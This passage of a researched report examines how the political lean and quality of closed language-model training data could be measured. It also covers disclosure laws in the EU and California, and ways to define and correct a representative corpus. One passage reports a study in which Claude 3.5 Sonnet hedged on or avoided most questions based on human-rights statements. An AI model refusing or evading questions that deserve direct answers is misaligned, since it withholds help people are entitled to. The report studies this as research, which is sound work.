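Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate from the tokens how much of the training text was polluted. Common tokens tend to have low numbers in the vocabulary, so the researchers fitted a curve relating a token's number to its frequency in open corpora. When they tested this method on mC4, they estimated that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14 per cent. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages mentioning one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5 per cent of the Chinese training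 data.

The researchers checked the estimate by mixing such pages into the Pile at 0.5 per cent and building a new tokenizer. The actress's name became token number 181,497, close to 185,946, its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary. But the Pile is mostly English, so the check tests the pages' share of a whole corpus rather than of its Chinese text. The researchers say they cannot verify the estimate.

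GPT-4o could correctly explain only 43.7 per cent of the polluted tokens, compared with 88 per cent of normal Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues think the spam was in the pretraining text but not in later training. OpenAI may instead have removed much of the spam after building the tokenizer, in which case outsiders could infer little from the vocabulary about what the model learned from.

### What the copyright cases revealed

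Lawsuits can force a company to disclose what it collected. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a case that three authors had brought against Anthropic. His *Order on Fair Use* says that the company downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and that it also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages. Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* gives the totals as over seven million pirated books and millions of purchased ones. The pirated copies included Books3 and at least five million files from Library Genesis, a pirate library, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

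These figures cover what Anthropic stored, not what it trained on. The company chose "various sets and subsets" of the library for different models, according to the order quoted in Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025). Another part of the order, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Anthropic Accused of Building Claude AI with 7 Million Pirated Books*, says that Anthropic kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them.

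Even if Anthropic had trained on every pirated copy once, the books' share of the training data would depend on the size of the corpus. Seven million books at 100,000 tokens each would come to 700 billion tokens, which would be 12 per cent of a training run as long as Olmo 3's but 2 per cent of one as long as Qwen 3's.

*Kadrey v. Meta* also centred on pirated books, including Books3. Meta won, and Cooper and colleagues found that the Llama models had memorised very little of most of the plaintiffs' books. Court records are the most direct evidence available about closed corpora, but they cover only material that someone sues over. People are unlikely to sue over spam, and copyright claims don't depend on whether a corpus leans left.

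### Could any of these methods measure lean or quality?

How much text a model has memorised from a source doesn't show what share of the corpus that source made up. *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* are each one title in Books3, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 240 times as much of *Harry Potter*, counting passages it would produce at least 1 per cent of the time. An auditor who counted memorised articles from left-wing and right-wing newspapers would learn which articles other sites had copied most. Adding up the results of membership tests doesn't work well either. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMSurgeon* for an early Olmo model with six broad sources of text, and their best result was 48 on a scale where 100 means that every estimated share is right.

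Outsiders can use a tokenizer to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data, but only if those kinds use different vocabularies. This makes it poorly suited to measuring political balance, because left-wing and right-wing writers use mostly the same words. Phrases that distinguish them, such as "death tax", contain a space, so they don't become tokens.

Luo and colleagues got much better results from text that the model generates. They gave each model neutral prompts, had a classifier sort the output by source, and used a confusion matrix to correct for the classifier's known errors, as in an audit of an open corpus. This method scored 94 on the early Olmo model and 86 on Olmo 3. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) used a similar method without prompts, and its estimates of how much of each model's training data came from the web correlated with the true figures at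 0.916.

The approach is promising for estimating how much low-quality text a training set contains. When Luo and colleagues trained small models on data with 5, 10 and 20 per cent toxic text, the estimates were 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent. An auditor could try the same with spam, if the spam is common and easy to recognise.

Political lean is harder to infer. A score of 86 means the method assigned nearly 14 per cent of Olmo 3's text to the wrong source. It put Wikipedia's share at 8.3 per cent, but the true figure was 0.04 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the documents in a typical open corpus have a detectable lean, so errors of that size would obscure the split between left and right. The method is also less accurate when categories resemble each other, as left-wing and right-wing articles on the same subject do. Its score fell to 30 when it was used to separate 87 programming languages.

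Luo and colleagues also warn that post-training can distort the estimates, and the public can use most closed models only after this step. An assistant's left-leaning text may come from the example answers used in post-training, so it is a poor guide to the political lean of the pretraining corpus.

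## What must companies disclose about training data, and what have they disclosed?

Outsiders can't measure the political lean of a secret corpus by testing the model, so they depend on what the developer discloses. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The US federal government has instead set political standards for the AI it buys.

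### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that the rule exists largely to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. It has covered new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Maynard reports in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

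Developers have to fill in a six-page form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025).

| Subject | What the developer states | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The actual amount |
| Public datasets | Which ones it used | How much of each it trained on |
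| Licensed, user and synthetic data | Whether it used them | Their share of the training tokens |
| Pages it crawled itself | Its crawlers' names and the top 10 per cent of domains by volume | How much came from each domain |
| Processing | How it handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content | How it judged quality |

The size bands are too wide to be very useful. Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, would share the middle band with a model trained on 2 billion tokens. Maynard found GPT-5.5 in the top band alongside SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. He notes that a developer who trained almost entirely on licensed text would give the same answer about licensing as one who used a single licensed dataset. The form doesn't cover mixture weights or the viewpoints in the text.

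An auditor studying political lean could use the list of domains to look up ratings for the news outlets on it. But the list covers only pages that the developer's own crawler collected, not those that came through Common Crawl. It could also be very long, at about 1.6 million names for the top tenth of a crawl with as many sites as C4, and it wouldn't show how much came from each domain.

### Which companies have filed?

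Published lists of which companies have filed training data summaries disagree, mostly because the situation changed quickly. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had described the training data for their new models in only a few sentences. A month later, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four, none from a leading developer, plus a similar document from Microsoft. Maynard, writing before enforcement began, listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as not having filed.

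OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the enforcement date. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38, and that 20 models seemed to lack one. The post quotes from Anthropic's summaries, so Anthropic had filed by then.

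AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries by early December 2026 and showed 46 models with missing summaries. It has nine entries for Anthropic and at least one each for Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI. It also lists summaries as missing for six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company on the list, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since joined it.

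The count of missing models is preliminary, because one summary can cover several releases. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures also apply to later releases in that model's lifecycle.

### How good are the summaries?

The lab grades summaries with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues devised. It has 242 items covering the form and how a company publishes it. An evaluator scores each applicable item 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the score by the item's importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards transparency, while accessibility and ease of comprehension count towards usefulness. The evaluator then averages the weighted scores and converts them to grades from A+ to F.

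This table compares the transparency scores of the best and worst of the first five documents. The Swiss AI Initiative wrote one for Apertus, a family of open models, and Microsoft wrote the other for Phi-4.

| Section | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87% | 87% |
| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled pages | 100% | 0% |
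| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Processing | 100% | 52% |

The Swiss team's and Microsoft's documents scored about the same for presentation and for identifying the model, and almost all of the difference in their scores came from the sections on data. The Swiss team filled in every field and marked the ones that didn't apply. Microsoft left out much of the section on user data. In the field on the use of public data, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft hadn't labelled the document as its EU summary, so the researchers may have graded a document that wasn't intended as one.

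A developer can get a high grade by filling in the form well, even if its data is poor or one-sided. Apertus got full marks for crawled pages and user data, although according to Maynard its developers reported using neither. A second evaluator checked the first one's work and recorded no disagreement, but this is a weaker test than having two people score separately. Some overall scores also don't match the described method. For Bielik, a Polish model, the section scores for usefulness average 83 per cent, but Blankvoort and colleagues give 71 per cent overall.

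Small open developers still do best on the December list. All six of the OpenAI summaries graded so far got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's grades are similar or slightly lower. According to the lab's August post, no company named the websites it crawled, although the form requires it, and most companies that used Common Crawl didn't specify which releases. With that information, anyone could look up the raw pages, though not which of them survived filtering. Some answers were also noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Maynard points out that nobody audits the answers.

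### California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
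- the number of data points, which can be a range
- whether the data includes copyrighted, purchased or licensed material, or personal information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that developers don't have to report on bias.

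OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the amount as "trillions of tokens". Anthropic's summary is more detailed, according to Goodwin, and explains that the company collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler. Neither company names a dataset.

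In mid-January, Goodwin noted a lack of postings from other developers, which would include Google. Google had already described its training data in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The card, quoted by Open Future, lists much the same broad categories, including public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data and synthetic data.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against xAI during the case. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) dates the order to 4 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and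 the law remains in force.

xAI makes the trade-secret argument in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The company says developers spend heavily on finding good data, especially from sources their competitors don't use, and that a public description of its data would help rivals copy its models. It adds that consumers care more about how a model performs than about its datasets.

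Whether xAI's argument succeeds depends on how much detail California demands. Sokhansanj argues that if the state accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. According to Popular AI, xAI's own disclosure names only broad groups of data. But Sokhansanj also thinks it could help xAI that the law applies back to 2022, because developers built the earlier systems before they knew they would have to describe the data.

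Open Future objects to corporate secrecy on different grounds, arguing that all the big developers train on essentially the same public text and so have little to hide. Open corpora do overlap heavily, but Google's bid for a bankrupt airline's internal emails suggests that companies also want text their rivals lack. Even naming such a source could help a competitor.

On free speech, xAI argued that California wanted to expose biased data and so influence what Grok says. Bernal rejected this argument in passages quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found that the phrase about bias in xAI's complaint came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from legislators, and that nothing in the law's text suggested a plan to change models' answers. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial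 speech, so the state would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under this test but hadn't shown that it was likely to.

Bernal also wrote that some people may choose or avoid a model because of "perceived political biases in training datasets", and they are entitled to do so. The broad categories in the summaries posted so far give them almost nothing to base that choice on.

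On appeal, xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California argues that requirements to disclose factual product information should face a less demanding test, as does the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A broad win for xAI could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reported.

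Musk complains that other companies' models learn from garbage, but his company, xAI, treats information about its datasets as a trade secret. If xAI wins, outsiders will be even less able to check whether Grok's training text is better.

### The federal rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of press reports, the White House budget office then turned these principles into purchasing guidance. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, drafted contract terms to enforce the principles. Suppliers would have to show that their systems comply and let the government test them, or risk losing the contract.

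The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies, said the draft was hard to implement and that its standards were vague and would expose suppliers to legal and financial risk. It also argued that perfect accuracy is impossible because language models produce probable answers, and asked the government to require only commercially reasonable efforts.

As SUN MEDIA describes them, these rules apply to the finished system rather than to its training data. A supplier could comply by changing its post-training or the instructions it gives the model, without replacing any pretraining text. SUN MEDIA's account mentions no requirement to disclose training data, although the full contract terms could include one. Judging whether an answer is neutral also requires a standard, and people disagree about what it should be.

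### What technical reports leave out

Developers also describe training data voluntarily, in the technical reports they publish with new models. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 reports on models and datasets to learn how developers remove harmful text before pretraining. They found eight approaches, from word lists to trained classifiers. For ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mentioned no such filtering, though the developers may still have done some.

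Openness has declined, according to the review. Google published C4 in both filtered and unfiltered versions, which let outsiders see what the filter had removed. Its report on Gemma, a later model, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

Such a general description could cover filters with opposite effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on English pages from a 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. A list of obscene words removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. A quality filter that favoured text like the pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1 per cent of mentions of Western women and 44.6 per cent of those of Western men.

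### Could a reader test the claims with these disclosures?

None of the required disclosures is enough to test whether a corpus is one-sided or mostly low-quality text. The EU form covers the removal of illegal content but not of spam or nonsense, and California requires developers to say only whether and why they cleaned the data.

Under AB 2013, readers could at least learn the rough size of each source if developers gave a range for every dataset instead of one total. Suppose a developer reported 5 to 10 trillion tokens of web pages and 50 to 100 billion tokens of licensed news. News would then be between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the stored text. But if the developer trained on the news four times and the web pages once, news would be between 2 and 7.4 per cent of the training mixture. To estimate the mixture, readers would also need to know how many times the developer trained on each source.

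Even the exact share of each source in the training data wouldn't reveal the data's political lean, because a source's name reveals little about the views in its text. Disclosures reveal least about the lean of post-training data. The example answers used to train Olmo 3 lean much further left than its pretraining text, but a summary like OpenAI's would describe such data only as information from human trainers, or as synthetic.

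Companies could let outsiders measure the political lean and quality of their training data without publishing the text. An independent auditor could draw a random sample from the training mixture on the company's computers, label it, and publish only the totals and error rates. Judging by Ceron and colleagues' audit, the labelling would cost little, though people would also have to check some of the labels. Neither the EU nor California requires such an audit.

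## What should a training corpus be representative of?

A corpus can over-represent an opinion only relative to something else, and critics of training data seldom say what. The word "representative" is also ambiguous. Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace its history in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* and find several conflicting meanings.

In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying part of a population instead of all of it. He wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the country, with every group in its true proportion. No sample can match a population on every characteristic, so someone has to choose which ones matter. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman used "representative" to describe the method of sampling rather than the sample. By his standard, a survey can overrepresent a small group if the researchers know everyone's chance of selection and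 weight the answers accordingly. A web crawl isn't representative in either sense, because it doesn't include groups in their true proportions and nobody knows the chance that a given piece of writing had of getting in.

People who build a corpus face a choice between ordinary writers and knowledgeable ones. Political representation involves much the same choice, since representatives may resemble the people they stand for or may simply know enough to act for them. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the difference with American crop reports. From the 1860s, the Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers with good judgment to estimate the harvests of a whole neighbourhood. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, it began asking farmers only about their own farms, and it later moved to random samples. These methods required typical farmers rather than unusually well-informed ones.

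### Six possible targets

**All people.** Bender and Gebru compared web text with the general population. The case for doing so is that AI products affect people everywhere, including those who have never written a web page. But a crawler can't collect what people haven't written. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) warns that the available text about many cultures is more likely to come from outsiders than from members of those cultures, which makes stereotypes more likely.

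**All speakers of a language.** Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that a developer should decide which variety of a language to model, then deliberately sample each of its dialects and the settings where people use it. A corpus of American English shouldn't consist mainly of text by highly educated, middle-class white people from big coastal cities. A broader sample would help a model understand more of its users and would include more groups' descriptions of themselves. Grieve and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that some English speakers write racist things, so a faithful sample of English would contain racism. They suggest giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups, or to outlooks that society wants to encourage. A corpus weighted this way would reflect how some people want society to be, and someone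 would have to choose which people.

There is a respectable case for a corpus that represents the world as it should be. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with mortality statistics. According to Chasalow and Levy, campaigners replied that figures from the era of slavery need not hold in the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the statistics.

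A training corpus could be representative of a country's voters. People who complain that AI leans left often assume this target, and Aldahoul and colleagues used voters as a yardstick for models' answers. There is a good case for treating the electorate as the fair reference on questions of value, since every citizen has one vote. However, a model that people use in a hundred countries would have to match a hundred electorates. Even within one country, there are several possible references. Xu and colleagues compared models with the American public, each party's supporters and the Supreme Court's justices, and they cite earlier work showing that the Court is more conservative than the public.

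The appeal of representing **everything written** is that nobody has to choose between viewpoints. Grieve and colleagues similarly define a language as all the texts people have produced in it, though they count conversations as texts too. But this target gives people influence in proportion to how much they write. Someone who posts a hundred times a day has a hundred times the influence of someone who posts once, and a spammer with a program has more than either.

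**Expert opinion.** *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, argues that journalists should aim for accuracy rather than balance. Wikipedia's policy of following reliable sources is based on a similar idea. A model trained on text that reflects expert opinion should make fewer factual mistakes. But while experts can estimate how many crimes a surveillance law would prevent, they have no special authority on how much privacy that is worth. People also disagree about who counts as an expert.

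A training corpus could represent a model's **intended users**. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, cited by Chasalow and Levy, proposed "user-representative sets", which contain equal amounts of data from every subgroup of users, however small, so that the product works for everyone who uses it. Identifying those users is difficult. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) points out that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, contains conversations only from people who accepted an offer of access. A chatbot's logs would also leave out people who gave up because it didn't understand their dialect, and people who are affected by a model without using it, such as a job applicant whose CV it reads.

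### One corpus, three verdicts

Suppose that 60 per cent of the political text in a corpus leans left and 40 per cent leans right. One simple way to compare it with a reference is the total variation distance,

$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$

where $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the corpus and $q_i$ is its share in the reference. The result is the fraction of the political text that would have to change category to produce a match. An auditor might treat anything up to 0.05 as close enough.

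| Reference (invented) | Left | Right | Distance | Verdict on the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split electorate | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | Too far left |
| Country's published news | 62% | 38% | 0.02 | About right |
| Survey of experts | 75% | 25% | 0.15 | Too far right |

The corpus is the same in every row, but its developer would have to use the right-leaning text 25 per cent more than now to match the electorate and 37.5 per cent less to match the experts.

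The result also depends on the distance measure. Xu and colleagues list earlier studies that used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the categories are. Suppose left is scored −1, neutral 0 and right 1, and a corpus differs from two references only in where 20 per cent of all documents fall. These documents are on the left in the corpus, on the right in the first reference and neutral in the second. The total variation distance is 0.20 for both references, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.40 for the first and 0.20 for the second.

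The comparison also mixes units, since an election counts people, a survey of the news counts articles, and a corpus is measured in documents or tokens. A single ratio also hides differences between issues, such as migration and the environment in RefinedWeb, so a correction that suited one would distort the other.

### Should both sides get equal weight?

People who want balance worry that a one-sided assistant will change users' minds without their noticing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 935 voters in which short conversations with language models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly a fifth of his supporters. There is also a moral argument that neutrality leaves people free to make up their own minds and allows for the possibility that the developer is wrong. Meta said it wanted Llama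 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" (quoted in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, 2025), and the American order on neutral AI reflects a similar concern.

The opposing worry is false balance. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) uses the term for coverage that presents people who deny a scientific finding as the equals of those who accept it. The paper describes an alternative that gives each position as much weight as the evidence supports, for example by inviting more scientists than deniers to a debate. In an experiment reported in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, "balanced" articles lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* finds false balance in coverage of a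 September 2025 announcement about the painkiller and autism, where news reports treated the American president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* goes further, arguing that the aims of post-training correlate strongly with left-leaning or liberal principles, so developers can't pursue those aims and remain neutral. That might explain part of the lean in assistants, but not the lean in web text, which predates post-training. The argument also gives developers no reason to favour the left on, say, the level of income tax.

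Much of this dispute is about the difference between facts and values. Giving equal weight to the claim that vaccines cause autism misleads people about a fact, but evidence can't determine how much weight each side of the death penalty debate should get. Many policy questions involve both facts and values. How many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is an empirical question, but deciding whether higher pay for other workers is worth that loss requires a value judgment. A single ratio of left-wing to right-wing text therefore can't suit every topic in a corpus.

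Balanced text also needn't lead to balanced answers. A model could learn from arguments on both sides of climate change and still state the scientific consensus. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether three small open models would switch to false balance when users expressed doubt about climate change, vaccines or evolution. In single exchanges about climate, none did, and Llama used roughly three times as much language asserting the consensus. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical, and its statements of climate facts weakened over five rounds of pressure. The study didn't vary the training text, so it can't show what a more balanced corpus would do.

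Training a model to be even-handed can go too far. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked models for opinions on statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought these statements deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, offered several viewpoints 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 per cent.

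### If neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no developer can be fully neutral. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and refusing to take part favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality can still be a matter of degree, they add, so they propose eight ways to approximate it:

- For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label it as biased.
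- Across many answers, a system can treat every user and topic alike, mirror each user's own politics, or publish its biases.
- Across the whole market, people can choose between models with different leanings.

Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing to answer frustrates people and may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. A model that mirrors its users may entrench what they already believe. Fisher and colleagues also note that the quality of the available text may differ between political viewpoints, in which case a developer who insisted on balance might have to include more misinformation. None of their eight proposals sets a ratio for the training corpus.

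Ceron and colleagues reject such a ratio, even though they found a lean to the left in every dataset they examined. They write that giving every opinion an equal opportunity could mean including defences of Nazism. They instead want developers to document the composition of the data clearly enough for others to trace a model's behaviour back to it. This is sensible, but developers still have to decide which mixture of data to use.

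### Who is missing?

Arguments about left and right can distract from groups with hardly any text. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels the web pages in FineWeb and its multilingual companion by region and cultural topic. It found text for every combination of region and topic it checked, but some regions had more than a hundred times as much as others. When it divided the text more finely, by locale, 7.7 per cent of the combinations had neither training text nor a benchmark, so a developer who relied on existing benchmarks wouldn't notice gaps in a model's knowledge there.

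*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* quotes a 2025 audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found that dataset creators at African or South American organisations account for less than 0.2 per cent of all tokens or hours of recording, and that relative coverage of languages and places had not improved significantly since 2013. The 0.2 per cent figure is based on who assembled the datasets, so it would exclude text by Nigerian writers that an American university collected.

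The amount of training text about a culture appears to affect what models know about it. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) looked for foods and clothes that a model had learned to associate with each of 110 cultures. It found at least one food for 97 of them, but at least one item of clothing for only 45. Cultures that appeared in more training documents tended to have more of these associations, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) starts from the premise that models fail on cultures that rarely appear in their training data, and tags 5.6 million examples from every stage of training to find where culture appears.

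A corpus can also have gaps within a single language. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six corpora, including C4, RefinedWeb and a collection of unpublished novels, for a bias towards American English. Grieve and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on American text, which would be more likely to misunderstand a British user who mentions the boot of a car.

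### Changing the text

Reweighting is the easiest way to change a corpus because the developer already has the text. It is practical for correcting partisan gaps. About 2 per cent of the documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled from Dolma 3 lean right, so a billion similar documents would include more than 20 million right-leaning ones. But the weights would depend on a classifier, so its mistakes about neutral pages would affect the new mixture.

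Small languages often have too little text for reweighting to go far. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a corpus for South African languages in which Afrikaans supplies 65 per cent of the training tokens and isiNdebele 0.02 per cent. The isiNdebele text is 818,549 tokens, about eight books' worth. Raising its share to 1 per cent would mean using it 47 times for every pass through the rest. The Olmo 3 team repeated even its best web text no more than seven times.

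The alternative is to find or create more text. The developers of *Sunflower* (2025), a model for Ugandan languages, gathered about a billion characters and had 750 million left after cleaning. Even at two characters per token, that would be less than 0.01 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. They also machine-translated English sentences into the languages with the least text. This teaches a model vocabulary and grammar, but English writers still chose the content.

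Rewriting is the most drastic option, and the evidence on Musk's version, Grokipedia, is discouraging. Vlahos and colleagues found that 39 per cent of the ratings of Grokipedia's articles on politicians were "biased", compared with 29.7 per cent for Wikipedia's. Their definition of neutrality was inspired by Wikipedia's policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia, but when they repeated part of the test without the definition, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same. Rewriting may also make a corpus more uniform. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which training on model-written text made later models' output less varied.

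### Correcting the model instead

Developers can leave the corpus unchanged and correct the model's answers in post-training. Phan and colleagues tested this on the open model Qwen3-14B. For each topic, another model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A judge model then placed Qwen's answer on a scale between them, and answers near the middle earned the highest reward. To discourage hedging, the researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score. They also trained Qwen on separate prompts that rewarded only helpfulness. The training used about 1,000 prompts in all.

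They tested the result on 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, with another model as judge.

| Model | Even-handed tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model had an advantage on this test because its training used the same list of rhetorical tricks that the judge checked for. Its improvement from 82 to 98 per cent on a separate test of even-handedness is more convincing. But the method still requires choosing a reference. Someone decided that Obama is the counterpart of Reagan, and if the model-written answers at either end are lopsided, the midpoint will be too. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint may not be where most people agree. They suggest aiming instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen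 people who discuss an issue before making recommendations.

The correction may also be shallow. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and it argued for abortion access as a right. The post-trained model described the policy and summarised both sides of the abortion debate. Tam also scored each model's internal activity along a line that separates Democratic from Republican tweets, and the post-trained model's scores spanned less than a quarter of the base model's range. The partisan pattern remained, however, and Tam warns that something like a guess at the user's party could reactivate it. Tam derived the line from the post-trained model's activity, so the base model's scores are harder to interpret.

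Post-training can also undo some of the benefit of a varied corpus. *Narrowing the Horizon* reports that researchers most often identify post-training as the main reason models' answers are less varied than their training text. According to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), generative models generally lose some diversity even when the training data reflects the world perfectly. A developer who wants varied answers therefore has to measure the answers as well as the corpus.

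### Several models, or a label

If no single model can suit everyone, people could choose between several. Grieve and colleagues point out that developers can adapt a base model to a dialect or region with further training instead of starting from scratch. Fisher and colleagues compare a market of openly different models to a country with many newspapers. They also note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so a varied market might add little to the range of views any one person sees. Such a market doesn't exist yet, because most models lean the same way.

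Choosing well would also require reliable labels. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on several dimensions and their likely sources, with separate versions for different countries. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) sets out more exact criteria for the training data. They require a developer to give each language's share of the documents to two significant figures and to break the corpus into subject areas more specific than "internet data". Neither disclosure would reveal a political lean, but a third party could measure one under another of the criteria, which requires direct access to the data.

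A label takes far less work than rebuilding a corpus and doesn't require agreement on what the corpus should represent. But it may not protect users much. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias.
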